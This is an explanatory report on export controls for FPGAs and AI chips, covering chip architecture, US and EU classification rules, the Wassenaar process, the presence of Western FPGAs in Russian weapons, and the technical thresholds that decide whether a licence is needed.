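# Export and supply controls on field-programmable gate arrays and AI chips: scope, rationale and enforcement

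## What FPGAs are and how export controls work

A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a chip whose logic circuits the user configures after manufacture. It contains many small circuit elements and switchable wires that the buyer's engineers can connect in different ways, whereas most chips have a circuit fixed at the factory. Telecoms companies put FPGAs in mobile base stations, and data centres, factories and stock traders use them too. Makers of radars, missiles and drones also use them, so the United States and some forty other governments treat the more capable ones as dual-use items (products with both civilian and military uses) and require a licence to send them to certain countries and buyers. Since 2022 the US has also restricted AI chips, the processors (usually data-centre GPUs) used to train and run AI models. The two sets of rules overlap because a large FPGA can also do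 the arithmetic these models require.

### Inside the chip

The basic element of an FPGA is the lookup table, a tiny memory that acts as a logic gate. A gate takes in ones and zeros and outputs a single one or zero. The designer stores the correct output for every possible combination of inputs instead of building the gate from transistors. A two-input table, the example in *Parallel Programming for FPGAs* (2018), has four possible input combinations and so stores four bits. Storing 0, 0, 0, 1 makes the table behave as an AND gate, and changing the bits to 0, 1, 1, 1 makes it an OR gate. A table with n inputs needs 2^n bits and can implement any logical function of those inputs. A six-input table, a common size in commercial chips, holds 64 bits.

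Each lookup table feeds a flip-flop, a one-bit memory that holds the table's output until the next tick of the chip's clock. Flip-flops let a circuit count, wait and keep track of its state, whereas lookup tables alone can only respond to their current inputs. Tables and flip-flops form logic blocks, and the blocks form a grid with wires running between them. *FPGA with Improved Routability and Robustness in 130nm CMOS* (2017) describes a small research chip in which connection blocks join each logic block to the passing wires, and a switch block at every crossing can send a signal on in any of the other three directions. Commercial chips use much the same layout on a far larger scale.

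Lookup tables are an inefficient way to multiply two numbers, so manufacturers also build in fixed circuits that each do one job. A DSP slice is a multiply-and-add circuit, useful for signal processing and AI. Block RAM stores data on the chip, in units of 36 kilobits in the Xilinx 7-series that *DRAB-LOCUS* (2019) used for an encryption circuit. Transceivers are high-speed serial links, rated in gigabits per second (Gb/s), that move data on and off the chip. According to *Bridging the Gap* (2020), such fixed blocks free logic blocks for other work and let the whole design run at a higher clock speed. The legal limits on FPGAs depend largely on how much data the transceivers can carry.

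An FPGA becomes a working circuit when it loads a configuration file called the bitstream. An engineer describes the circuit in a hardware language, and the manufacturer's software translates the description into a string of bits. As *ARIANNA* (2025) explains, each bit sets part of the chip's fabric, such as a routing switch or one entry in a lookup table. Most FPGAs hold these bits in memory that goes blank when the power goes off, so they reload the file at every start.

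FPGAs are awkward for export controls because identical chips can become a base-station filter in one country and a radar processor in another. An inspector cannot tell which by examining the chips beforehand, so the regulator can only go by how capable the chip is and who is buying it.

FPGAs vary enormously in capability. The Insider's *Poor man's lend-lease*, an investigation of Russian chip imports, compares an old Xilinx part that has 11,520 logic cells to a recent one that has 8,938,000. The recent part costs more than $80,000, roughly a thousand times as much as the old one.

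### One filter on three kinds of chip

In an interview on SemiWiki, chip analyst Ian Cutress places computing hardware on a spectrum from the CPU through the GPU and the FPGA to the ASIC, a chip with one custom circuit. Chips closer to the ASIC end are more efficient but less flexible.

A digital filter lets a radio receiver keep one band of frequencies and throw away the rest. Each output sample is a weighted sum of recent input samples. With 64 weights the formula is

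y[n] = h₀·x[n] + h₁·x[n−1] + … + h₆₃·x[n−63]

where x is the incoming signal and the h values are the weights. If 400 million samples arrive each second, the filter needs 64 × 400 million, or 25.6 billion, multiplications a second, and it can never fall behind.

On an FPGA, the engineer assigns one DSP slice to each of the 64 weights. All the slices multiply at once, each adds its product to a running total, and the chip produces a finished sample on every cycle of a 400-megahertz clock. If the radio standard changes, the engineer can reconfigure the chip by loading a new file.

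A modern GPU can do many trillions of multiplications a second, so 25.6 billion is a light load. But a GPU runs software on data in its memory, so samples have to collect into a batch before thousands of arithmetic units process them together and the results go back out. This works very well for AI training, where the batches are huge, but poorly for a radio that needs its answer within a microsecond. A data-centre GPU also draws hundreds of watts, while an FPGA with only this filter on it would typically draw a small fraction of that. However, implementing a new design on a GPU takes only programmers' time, and programmers who can write for GPUs are much easier to find than engineers who can design circuits.

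A custom chip needs only the 64 multipliers and the wires between them. It has no spare switches or configuration memory, so it is smaller and faster than the FPGA and uses less power. But designing a chip for an advanced manufacturing process takes a year or more and costs tens of millions of dollars, and a serious mistake means paying for much of the work again.

Whether a custom chip or an FPGA is cheaper depends on volume. Suppose the custom design costs $20 million more than the FPGA design, each custom chip costs $100, and each FPGA costs $4,000. (The Insider reports the last figure for high-performance Altera parts; the others are illustrative.) The custom chip pays for itself after 20,000,000 ÷ 3,900, or about 5,100 units. If a $200 FPGA would do the job, the break-even point rises to 200,000 units. So FPGAs suit buyers who need hundreds or thousands of units, need them soon, or expect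 to change the design later. Telecoms equipment often fits that description, as does much military electronics.

FPGAs also have an advantage on some unusual problems that consist of very many similar calculations. The Noctua 2 supercomputer at the University of Paderborn used them to find the ninth Dedekind number, a famous quantity in combinatorics, in five months. According to The Insider, an ordinary laptop would need several hundred thousand years.

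### Who makes FPGAs

Two American companies, Xilinx and Altera, have led the FPGA market for decades. AMD announced its purchase of Xilinx in 2020 and completed it in 2022. Intel bought Altera in 2015, and in April 2025 it agreed to sell 51% to the investment firm Silver Lake at a price that valued the whole company at $8.75 billion (Intel, 2025). Altera (2025) reported the sale complete on 15 September 2025. Intel kept the other 49%, and Verdict reports that MGX, an investor from the United Arab Emirates, joined Silver Lake in buying the majority stake. On 15 September 2026, Altera said that it had filed confidentially for a US stock market listing, which could raise over $2 billion, according to Reuters in KSL's *Silver Lake, Intel-backed Altera confidentially files for US IPO*.

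The other main suppliers, Lattice and Microchip, are also American. Lattice concentrates on small, low-power parts, and Microchip is strong in parts for space and defence.

Most of these firms design their FPGAs but have other companies fabricate them. TSMC in Taiwan makes AMD's advanced FPGAs. Intel makes Altera's newest families, and TSMC makes several older ones. Lattice uses outside manufacturers that include TSMC and Samsung, and UMC, another Taiwanese manufacturer, makes Microchip's PolarFire family. A chip designed and sold by an American company may therefore never enter the United States, so US law has had to find ways to control chips made abroad.

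### One export, step by step

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, controls exports of dual-use items under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The EAR cover goods in the United States, US-origin goods anywhere in the world and, through the foreign direct product rule, some goods that foreign factories make with US technology or equipment. Sending a covered item from one foreign country to another, called a "reexport", can also need a licence, as can transferring it between two parties in the same foreign country.

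Suppose a distributor in California receives an order for 100 high-end FPGAs from a company in Shenzhen that builds mobile base stations.

The distributor first has to classify the chip. BIS's catalogue of controlled products, eCFR's *The Commerce Control List* (2026), gives each entry an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). The more capable FPGAs fall under 3A001. The 3 stands for electronics, the A for physical goods rather than software or technology, and the last digits identify the entry. Manufacturers usually supply the ECCN of their own parts, and an exporter in doubt can ask BIS for a ruling. Items that are subject to the EAR but not on the list are classified as EAR99, and most of them can go to most places without a licence.

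The exporter then checks the destination. Every entry on the list gives one or more reasons for control, such as national security or anti-terrorism, and each reason corresponds to a column in a table called the Commerce Country Chart. A mark where that column meets the country's row means the export needs a licence. For FPGAs under 3A001, the main reason is national security, and the chart requires a licence for China but not for Germany. China also belongs to Country Group D:5, the US list of arms-embargoed countries, which is subject to several stricter rules. Everything on the Commerce Control List needs a licence to go to Russia, according to Mondaq's *Current state of US export controls* (2025), so the chart hardly matters for Russia any more.

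The distributor must also check the buyer and the use. The Entity List names foreign organisations that cannot receive specified US-controlled items without a licence, and for many of them this includes EAR99 goods. Other rules bar certain military uses whoever the buyer is. In practice, these checks rely on paperwork and some site visits. The Insider describes a foreign company that buys Altera FPGAs at $4,000 or more apiece. The manufacturer asks for a letter naming the final recipient, and two or three people visit the company's premises, even when the order is for a handful of chips. The visits are made because the letters are often wrong, but The Insider also found that sellers routinely skip them.

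If the sale needs a licence, an exception may remove the requirement. Each entry on the Commerce Control List shows which exceptions are available. LVS covers shipments below a set value, GBS covers a broad group of friendlier countries, and STA covers close partners of the United States if certain conditions are met. None of the three covers a sale to a buyer in China, so the distributor has to apply for a licence.

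The applicant files online with BIS, listing the part numbers, the quantity, the parties and the intended use. BIS shares the application with the Departments of Defense, State and Energy, which can object. A presidential order gives the agencies 90 days to settle a case or refer it to the president, but time spent waiting for more information doesn't count, and difficult cases take longer. BIS can approve the sale, approve it with conditions, refuse it, or return the application without a decision.

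After shipping, the distributor keeps the records for five years. If the Shenzhen company later wants to transfer some of the chips to another firm, that transfer may need separate permission.

### From the Wassenaar list to national law

Much of the technical wording in 3A001 comes from the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among 42 states on a common list of arms and dual-use items to control. It replaced COCOM, the Cold War committee through which Western states kept advanced technology from the Soviet bloc. According to NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement*, COCOM's 17 members began negotiating a successor in November 1993, when they also wanted to ease Russia's access to high technology. Russia joined the new body and is still a member. China and Taiwan have never joined, although Taiwanese factories make many of the chips in question.

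Wassenaar is a political commitment with no court or inspectors. Members agree on a control list, then each writes it into its own law and makes its own licensing decisions. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes that no member can veto another's exports.

In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) amends the Commerce Control List by publishing a rule, which can come more than a year after members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agree on a change. Members made one set of decisions in December 2021; BIS put four of them into force in August 2022 and the rest in early 2023, through *Implementation of 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions* (2023). One of those changes raised the limit for controlled computers from 29 to 70 "weighted teraflops", a measure of calculating speed, because ordinary commercial servers were about to exceed the old limit. Without updates,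 any numerical limit catches more everyday products each year, so members must regularly agree on new limits to keep the control list's original scope.

The European Union has a single control list, Annex I of its dual-use regulation, which the Commission replaces about once a year. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025) is one such replacement and applies directly in all 27 member states, though national authorities still issue most of the licences. The numbering largely matches the American one, so an FPGA classified under 3A001 in the United States is usually under 3A001 in the EU. Under a general note in the annex, mounting a controlled chip on an uncontrolled board does not exempt it from control if the chip is the principal element of the product and the buyer could feasibly remove it.

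Britain kept the EU list in its own law after leaving the EU and now amends its version separately. Japan's list is in a cabinet order under the Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act, with the Wassenaar dual-use goods in items 5 to 15. The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry administers the list. On 11 November 2025, the cabinet approved the latest revision reported in the University of Liège's *Chaudfontaine Newsletter* (2025).

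The Wassenaar Arrangement decides by consensus, so a single member can block a change. CSIS's *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy* puts the time to add a new technology at up to three years, with only one plenary meeting a year. Changing the control lists has become much harder since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. In its memorandum on the 2025 regulation, the European Commission said that the international regimes had made few list changes in 2024 "as a result of the behaviour of Russia". *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, a yearbook chapter from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), attributes the failure of several proposed additions to a Russian veto. Russia has also held up new members, according to a Montenegrin government document cited in The Geopost's *Russia prevents Montenegro from joining international agreement on arms export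 control* (2025). The other members have no easy way to remove Russia, because any decision would need its consent.

The Wassenaar Arrangement still updates its control lists. At the December 2025 plenary, members revised entries on lasers, cameras and seabed surveying equipment and dropped some underwater lighting that no longer had military significance, according to the arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025). The changes the chair mentioned are modest, and none concerns advanced chips.

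Governments that want more controls have bypassed the blockage by agreeing on them with like-minded states and putting them straight into national law, an approach called "Wassenaar minus one". CSIS mentions Britain, Japan and Norway among the countries that have responded to the regime's weaknesses. In the EU, individual member states first did this through national lists, which the Commission publishes as a compilation. According to Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026), any member state may then require a licence for items on another's list. This still left the same product controlled in one EU country but not in another.

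The 2025 regulation was an attempt to fix this. It added items that all EU states had endorsed but that "could not be unanimously agreed" in the international regimes, according to the University of Liège's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025*. These include a new entry, 3A502.i, for user-configurable field programmable logic devices (the legal term for the family of chips that includes FPGAs), listed in Mondaq's *European Commission revises dual-use list*. An EU update that took effect on 20 November 2026 expanded the integrated circuits under a neighbouring entry, 3A501, according to *Check your material master* (2026) by the trade software company AEB.

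Exporters of programmable chips can no longer rely on the Wassenaar list alone, even in countries that follow it faithfully. All 42 members still broadly share the older controls, but the newer ones apply only where governments have chosen to adopt them. Russia, which helped cause this split, has no say in what the newer controls contain.

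## Why governments restrict programmable chips

Governments restrict FPGAs and AI chips for two distinct reasons. The first, component denial, is to keep useful parts out of weapons. An FPGA gives a weapons maker custom signal processing in small volumes without paying to design or fabricate a chip, so a maker that can't buy FPGAs should end up with worse weapons, or with the same weapons later and at greater expense. The second, compute denial, is to stop a rival from collecting enough computing power to train AI models with military and intelligence uses.

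Component denial matters even if each missile uses only one chip, and that chip can be slow and twenty years old. Training an advanced AI model, by contrast, takes thousands of recent chips working together, so compute denial concerns a country's total stock far more than any single chip.

### What an FPGA does in a weapon

Weapons makers like FPGAs for much the same reasons as makers of telecoms equipment do. *Field-Programmable Chips (FPGAs) in Critical Applications* (2024), a study by the computer security firm IOActive, adds a reason that matters more to armies, which keep equipment in service for a long time. An FPGA lets them load a new encryption algorithm or adapt to a new mission without replacing expensive hardware.

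A radar sends out radio waves and listens for reflections. According to *Disrupting Russian Air Defence Production* (2025), by the London defence think tank the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), the reflected energy gives the object's position, and the change in its frequency gives the object's speed. Radio waves travel 300 metres in a microsecond, so each extra microsecond of delay puts the target another 150 metres away. A target approaching at 300 metres per second raises the frequency of a 10-gigahertz signal by 20 kilohertz, or two parts in a million. The echo is often weaker than the noise around it. To find it, the receiver compares the incoming signal with a copy of the transmitted pulse at every possible delay, applying the multiply-and-add filter described earlier each time.

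Modern radars have hundreds or thousands of small antennas on one flat surface. To look in a particular direction, the radar delays each antenna's signal by a slightly different amount and adds the signals together. If it does this digitally, each additional direction requires another set of multiplications on the same data. An FPGA can give each antenna its own circuit and run all the circuits at once. The Insider provides indirect but fairly good evidence that Russian radar makers rely on FPGAs, based on purchases by Russian design bureaus and on patent applications.

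A missile's navigation unit estimates its position by adding up measurements of acceleration and rotation from inertial sensors, so the errors add up too. An accelerometer that reads 0.01 metres per second squared too high will put the missile ½ × 0.01 × 600², or 1,800 metres, off course after ten minutes. Satellite navigation can correct this drift, usually through a Kalman filter, which repeatedly blends the two estimates and gives more weight to whichever is currently more reliable. *FPGA-Based Real-Time Embedded System for RISS/GPS Integrated Navigation* (Abdelfatah, Georgy and colleagues, 2011) describes such a system, built on an FPGA for ordinary land vehicles. A cruise missile uses the same mathematics but needs better sensors.

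Satellite signals are very faint when they reach the ground, so they are easy to jam. Russia counters jamming with an antenna called Kometa, which has several receiving elements. A processor can cancel whatever arrives from the jammer's direction by weighting and adding the signals from these elements. In principle, twelve elements can cancel eleven jammers, but the weights have to change continually as the weapon turns. Militarnyi, a Ukrainian defence news site, reports that the twelve-element version on Russia's extended-range glide bombs contains an Altera gate array and a Swiss satellite receiver. The gate array presumably calculates and applies the weights.

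Besides broadcasting noise, a jammer can deceive a radar by recording its pulse and sending back an altered copy. If the jammer holds the copy for ten microseconds, the radar shows a false target 1.5 kilometres behind the real one. If it also shifts the frequency, the false target appears to move at a different speed. The jammer has to respond within microseconds, which favours an FPGA over a processor running software. Its designers also have to keep revising it as the enemy changes its radar signals, which favours an FPGA over a custom chip.

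Russia's Azart military radio is a well-documented example of an FPGA in secure communications. Two Azart radios can jump together between frequencies up to 20,000 times a second, which makes them hard to overhear or locate. IOActive's researchers think that a Xilinx Spartan-6 FPGA on the main board probably controls the jumping. Later updates lowered the radio's minimum frequency from 27 megahertz to 100 kilohertz, the kind of change that reprogrammable hardware makes possible. Russia had advertised the radio as a domestic product. The FPGA is a consumer-grade chip from a family that Xilinx released in 2009, although Xilinx also sold a defence-grade version. In May 2024, authorised American distributors charged about $227 for the chip, while sellers on AliExpress asked as little as $8.47.

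The United States had makers of surveillance equipment in mind, as well as arms manufacturers, when it tightened its rules for Russia, China and Venezuela in 2020. The Insider reports that FPGAs are especially good at filtering internet traffic and at recognising faces in video from many cameras. It also found Xilinx chips in Russian encryption hardware.

### What investigators have found in recovered weapons

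Before 2022, the argument for restricting components was based mostly on what FPGAs could do. Since then, investigators have had thousands of parts from the war in Ukraine to examine.

The first large study, RUSI's *Silicon Lifeline* (Byrne, Somerville and colleagues, August 2022), examined 27 Russian systems, including cruise missiles, communications equipment and electronic warfare complexes. It found at least 450 types of foreign-made component, according to The Times' *Russian weapons used against Ukraine contain western electronics* (2022). At least 80 types were subject to US export controls, according to Foreign Policy's *Technology Controls Can Strangle Russia*. A Kh-101 cruise missile, a type Russia has often fired at Ukrainian cities, had 31 foreign components, and Dawn's *Western parts found in Russian weapons used in Ukraine, says think tank* names Xilinx and Intel among the manufacturers.

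A Kh-101 missile hit the Okhmatdyt children's hospital in Kyiv in July 2024. The Insider identifies the Xilinx chip in the missile's navigation system as the XC2V1000, which has 11,520 logic cells and belongs to a family from the early 2000s.

Ukraine's Defence Intelligence, which publishes photographs and markings of recovered parts in its War & Sanctions database, has found even older designs. War & Sanctions' *Kh-101 Missile* (2024) shows the XCV150, a smaller Xilinx FPGA designed in the late 1990s, on a flight computer board. War & Sanctions' *Missile Kh-101* (2024) gives 2009 as the year of manufacture for another XCV150, whose marking includes the digits 0917, apparently the year and week. The corresponding digits on the first chip are 0437, which would date it to September 2004. Russia was still using the XCV150 in a missile built in early 2023, according to War & Sanctions' *Missile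 Kh-101 №3152631314019 (produced 1Q2023)*.

Other Russian weapons besides the Kh-101 contain Xilinx and Altera chips. The Insider reports chips from both companies in the navigation systems of the Iskander and Kalibr missiles, and Xilinx chips more advanced than the XC2V1000 in the Lancet attack drone. Kyiv Independent's *Kyiv’s frustration boils as flow of Western chips for Russian missiles continues* describes an internal document that lists both brands in the Kinzhal, an air-launched ballistic missile. War & Sanctions' *Automated workplace of the 1B1003 command and observation vehicle* (2024) documents a Xilinx FPGA in a vehicle that directs artillery fire. Russian designers seem to reuse their electronics. Conflict Armament Research, a British organisation that traces weapons found in war zones, found that parts of the on-board computers in the Kh-101 and the Ka-52 helicopter are identical.

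The most recent large release came in late August 2026, when Ukraine's Defence Intelligence listed 140 Russian and foreign components it had identified in the 9M723, the Iskander-M system's ballistic missile, according to LB.ua's *Ukraine’s Defence Intelligence Publishes Data on 35 Firms Involved in Producing Russia’s* (2026). The UK Defence Journal reports that American companies made 63 of the components and Russian companies only about a quarter. In a unit that processes flight data for the missile's laser gyroscope, five of the 43 identified parts were Russian. The agency counted FPGAs among the "most critical components", in a statement quoted in TechRadar's *Ukrainian intelligence exposes 35 firms*, and it named Xilinx among the manufacturers.

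The published parts come from the 9M723 in general, although TechRadar and others attributed them to the Iskander-1000, a newer version with a claimed range of up to 550 kilometres. The agency announced the new missile in the same release and said that it differs mainly in its larger propulsion section and launcher, so the electronics are probably similar.

Investigators from outside Ukraine have reached findings similar to those of Ukrainian agencies, which choose what to publish and whose government wants tighter sanctions. *Tracking the Components of Missiles and UAVs Used by Russia in Ukraine* (Hayes, 2025) draws on more than 12,000 components that Conflict Armament Research documented in Russian, Iranian and North Korean weapons. FPGAs were among them, and a third of the parts in the Russian missiles and drones carried the marks of American-owned companies. Some of the parts were counterfeit,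 so a mark does not prove who made a part. It also does not show that the manufacturer sold anything to Russia, because chips are usually diverted later in the supply chain, often after a distributor has sold them.

### Old, cheap and hard to replace

The teardowns show that Russian weapons makers use American FPGAs. It is harder to say whether this justifies restricting FPGAs, and the age of the chips is the fact that counts most against restrictions.

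Export controls on FPGAs mostly target the powerful ones. The XC2V1000 has no high-speed transceivers, so a limit on transceiver speed would not cover it. Most of the other foreign parts in RUSI's study were also too ordinary to control. Many were the same as parts in microwave ovens and other household goods, according to Reuters' *Russian weapons in Ukraine powered by hundreds of Western parts, report says* (2022). Online.UA's *Russia still uses Western components in its weapons* reports that the kind of FPGA in the missile that hit Okhmatdyt is also used in fire alarms and modems. Restricting only the best chips protects against future weapons, or against demanding uses such as advanced radar, but does little about the cruise missiles that Russia fires today.

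But an old chip can be hard to replace. A configuration file works only on the FPGA model it was compiled for, and the circuit board has to match the chip's pins and voltages. To switch to another chip, engineers would have to adapt the design, lay out a new board and repeat much of the testing. That would explain why a missile built in 2023 still contained an XCV150. This dependence supports component denial in principle, but not through performance limits, because an existing weapon needs a chip that fits, whatever its performance. Rules based on the buyer or the destination can cover an XCV150, and the United States has banned shipments of all FPGAs to Russia since 2022.

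Civilian demand also makes FPGAs hard to control. The Insider attributes the growth in FPGA sales mainly to data centres, AI and telecommunications, and military needs are tiny by comparison. B4Ukraine's *78% of Iskander Navigation Microelectronics Are US-Origin* reports a statement by Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, that Russia can produce up to 1,300 ballistic missiles a year. If each missile needed ten FPGAs (an illustrative number), a year's production would take 13,000 chips, which a smuggler could move in a few boxes. Each extra restriction, meanwhile, falls mostly on legitimate buyers. FPGAs are no less useful in weapons as a result, but these difficulties weaken the claim that governments can keep them from weapons makers without unreasonably burdening legitimate buyers.

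However, Russia's leading chipmaker, Mikron, offers only two FPGA models and the Voronezh Semiconductor Devices Plant only three, according to The Insider, and all five are roughly comparable to the simplest Xilinx and Altera parts. *What is Oreshnik Made Of?* (2026), by the Ukrainian anti-corruption organisation NAKO, lists Mikron's manufacturing processes as 180 and 90 nanometres, with a limited capability at 65. Smaller numbers mean denser and faster circuits. Samsung made the Azart radio's FPGA, a consumer chip from 2009, on a 45-nanometre process, so Russia's best factory could not have made it.

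Russia could probably make a chip like the Xilinx XC2V1000 in the Kh-101 missile. Xilinx built it on a 150-nanometre process, which is coarser than the 90-nanometre process at the Russian chipmaker Mikron. For parts of that generation, the obstacles are more likely to be the design work, the accompanying software and the cost of requalifying the missile. Gary Somerville, who co-wrote the RUSI report, said in VOA's *‘Silicon Lifeline’* (2022) that Russia did not seem able to reproduce many critical chips "to the same level of sophistication and at scale".

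The evidence on whether Russia can do without foreign parts is mixed. NAKO verified about 470 components from two Oreshnik missiles, an intermediate-range type that Russia first used in November 2024, and traced them to 25 Russian and Belarusian companies. Most of the parts were simple and dated from 2014 to 2018. A modern missile can evidently fly on largely domestic electronics, but NAKO warns that debris from two strikes cannot show complete self-sufficiency. The Oreshnik is also unusual in that it reuses technology from Russia's intercontinental missiles, and the investigators found no satellite navigation equipment in the wreckage.

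Hayes describes a quicker change in a Kh-69 cruise missile recovered in August 2024. Russian parts made up 29% of its components made in 2021, 90% of those made in 2023 and 94% of those made in 2024. This apparent substitution may not extend to FPGAs, because the examples Hayes gives are transistors and voltage converters, which are far easier to make. Even in that missile, slightly more than half of all the dated components were foreign. Shahed-type attack drones still depended almost wholly on foreign components. Investigators identified the brand of more than 1,400 components in 20 of these drones, and all but 15 were foreign.

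Russia seems to have failed to replace foreign components in its Kalibr missile. It began switching to domestic components in 2023 but then went back to imports, according to a Ukrainian defence ministry statement reported in Euromaidan Press' *We have guidance at home* (2026). The ministry says foreign parts now make up 80–90% of the boards in the homing system. The switch to domestic components may have made the missile perform worse.

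NAKO's analysis of the Iskander's inertial navigation system helps explain the pattern. B4Ukraine, a coalition that campaigns for sanctions, reports that 78% of the identified parts were of US origin. The four countries listed account for 100% of the parts and Russia is not among them, so the figure seems to cover only foreign parts and is little guide to overall dependence. The chips' functions are more informative. The chips convert, process and store signals, while the parts Russia has managed to replace tend to be simpler. FPGAs are among the parts that are hard to replace.

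The case for denying Russia foreign components is sound, but narrower than the phrase "critical components" suggests. Russia needs foreign FPGAs for some of its weapons and could replace them only slowly. But it needs only small numbers of them, often models that the main technical limits do not cover.

### Compute denial in the US government's own terms

The official case for restricting AI chips mostly concerns the AI models they can train and barely mentions chips as parts in weapons. In the rule that revised its first AI chip controls, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2023) described advanced chips and supercomputing capacity as critical to weapons of mass destruction, advanced weapons systems and high-tech surveillance, all of which it wanted to limit. AI models trained on the chips could improve the design and use of all three. BIS wrote that China wanted the chips for such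 models because it aimed to overtake America and its allies in military strength.

Quantity and timing matter in this argument because each chip that arrives before a ban adds to the total and keeps working afterwards. Some companies complained that the original controls of October 2022 gave them no time to prepare. BIS replied that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile parts for future supercomputers.

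The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November 2026, extends the same reasoning to chips that never enter China. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the exporter knows that the centre will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to companies headquartered in China or another country in Group D:5, or in Macau. A company can train a model just as well on rented chips in Malaysia as on chips in Shanghai. The aim of keeping components out of weapons would not justify the rule, because a missile has to carry its own electronics.

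The 2026 rule also lists more dangers. BIS uses the term "SI" (Super Intelligence), which a presidential order has substituted for AI, and says that advanced models could help to develop weapons of mass destruction and more effective conventional weapons. It also warns of "coordinated cyber-espionage and targeted cyber-disruption, algorithmic theft, and weaponized disinformation". BIS is concerned about running models as well as training them. It exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people, because it does not consider them the same kind of threat. By exempting them, BIS accepts that the danger depends on how computing power is used, which raises the question of how anyone outside a data centre can check what its chips are doing. Critics also dispute how much military advantage the restrictions deny.

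AI hardware can be a weapon component too. Ukrainian specialists recovered an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer for running AI models, from a Russian S-71M cruise missile, according to B4Ukraine. The Royal Australian Air Force describes a recovered weapon containing compact hardware capable of 275 trillion operations a second, the figure Nvidia advertises for its top Jetson Orin. The air force suggests that the hardware was meant to let the weapon choose its own targets. One such module is useless for training an advanced model, so component denial is the only reason to restrict it. Conversely, if a company linked thousands of large FPGAs together to train or run AI models, the argument for restricting them would be compute denial, whether or not they could be used in a missile.

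## The technical limits that decide whether an FPGA needs a licence

Whether US law controls an FPGA depends mainly on how much data it can move on and off the chip. In the August 2026 text on eCFR, paragraph a.7 of ECCN 3A001 covers FPGAs that have either more than 700 single-ended digital inputs/outputs or an "aggregate one-way peak serial transceiver data rate" of 500 Gb/s or more.

### Counting connections

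The inputs/outputs are the general-purpose pins through which the chip exchanges signals with the rest of the board. A single-ended connection carries its signal on one wire. Faster signals often travel on a pair of wires, which uses two single-ended connections. A chip that offers 351 pairs therefore has 702 inputs/outputs and is over the limit, which applies only to chips with more than 700.

For the transceivers, the exporter multiplies two numbers:

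aggregate rate = peak one-way rate of each transceiver × number of transceivers

A chip with sixteen links at 28 Gb/s has a total rate of 448 Gb/s, which is below the limit, but at 32 Gb/s per link the total is 512 Gb/s, which is above it. Manufacturers often sell one design in several speed grades, so one chip can exceed the limit while another with identical circuits does not. Some brochures add the traffic in both directions, which would double the 448 Gb/s figure to 896 Gb/s, but the legal limit applies to one direction only.

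The formula is less clear for a chip whose transceivers run at different speeds. Suppose it has 8 transceivers at 32 Gb/s and 16 at 12.5 Gb/s. Adding up their individual rates gives 456 Gb/s, but the definition, read literally, multiplies the peak rate by all 24 transceivers, which gives 768 Gb/s, well over the limit.

### Chips that digitise radio signals

A digital radio or radar first uses an analogue-to-digital converter to turn the incoming wave into numbers, by measuring its voltage at regular intervals. The converter can capture a band of frequencies at most half as wide as its sample rate, the number of measurements it takes per second. Its resolution, in bits, limits how faint a signal it can pick out beside a strong one. A 14-bit converter distinguishes 2^14, or 16,384, voltage levels.

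Paragraph a.14 of 3A001 covers chips that combine such a converter with circuits that store or process its output. It therefore applies to the RFSoC, which puts an FPGA, processors and fast converters on one chip. Paragraph a.5.a covers converters sold on their own, mostly with stricter limits.

| Resolution | Converter alone (a.5.a): controlled above | Converter with storage or processing (a.14): controlled above |
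|---|---|---|
| 8 or 9 bits | 1,300 million samples/s | 1,300 million samples/s |
| 10 or 11 bits | 600 million | 1,000 million |
| 12 or 13 bits | 400 million | 1,000 million |
| 14 or 15 bits | 250 million | 400 million |
| 16 bits or more | 65 million | 180 million |

The limit is, oddly, looser for the more complete product. A standalone 14-bit converter running at 300 million samples a second is controlled, but a chip that contains the same converter and also processes the data is not controlled under a.14.

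AMD's XCZU47DR, an RFSoC at the centre of a 2026 dispute over sales in China, far exceeds the sampling limit in a.14. *分析师向AMD开炮* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 快科技, lists eight 14-bit input converters that each take 5 billion samples a second, 12.5 times the limit of 400 million. Each can capture up to 2.5 gigahertz of spectrum at once, compared with 200 megahertz for a converter at the limit. Having eight converters doesn't change the classification, because a.14 uses the rate of the fastest single channel unless the converters can take turns sampling one signal. The chip also has 4,272 DSP slices and several processor cores, so it clearly meets the second condition, which is that it can store or process the data. Its eight output converters, which turn numbers back into radio waves, don't count under a.14.

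快科技 gives the XCZU47DR's classification as 3A001.a.14. The chip probably does not also come under a.7, which covers ordinary FPGAs, because chips in its family typically have a few hundred user inputs/outputs and sixteen transceivers that run at about 28 Gb/s each, or about 448 Gb/s in total. If so, an exporter who checked only a.7 would wrongly conclude that the chip was uncontrolled.

The wording of a.14 matters for FPGAs because a blank FPGA does nothing until someone configures it. For a few months in 2020, the US text covered only chips that "perform" the conversion and processing, which might have let a seller argue that a blank RFSoC was exempt. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2018 Plenary Decisions Implementation* (2020) changed the wording in December to "perform or are programmable to perform". BIS called the change a correction of a drafting error and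 said its policy had not changed.

Mounting an RFSoC on a circuit board does not avoid the limits either, because a neighbouring entry, 3A002.h, covers boards and equipment that digitise signals. Its limit for 14-bit converters is the same, at 400 million samples a second.

### Radiation and temperature

An FPGA can also need a licence because of the conditions it can survive, however small or slow it is.

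Paragraph a.1 covers radiation-hardened chips. Radiation is a particular problem for FPGAs that keep their configuration in ordinary memory. A particle that flips a bit in most chips corrupts a piece of data, but in an FPGA it can rewire the circuit. Satellites need protection against this, and so do weapons that have to work near a nuclear explosion. A chip comes under a.1 if its maker designed or rated it to withstand any one of the following:

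- a total dose of 5,000 grays (500,000 rads), roughly a thousand times the dose that would kill a person
- a burst of 5 million grays per second without upsetting the circuit
- 5 × 10^13 neutrons per square centimetre, although this test exempts one common type of chip structure

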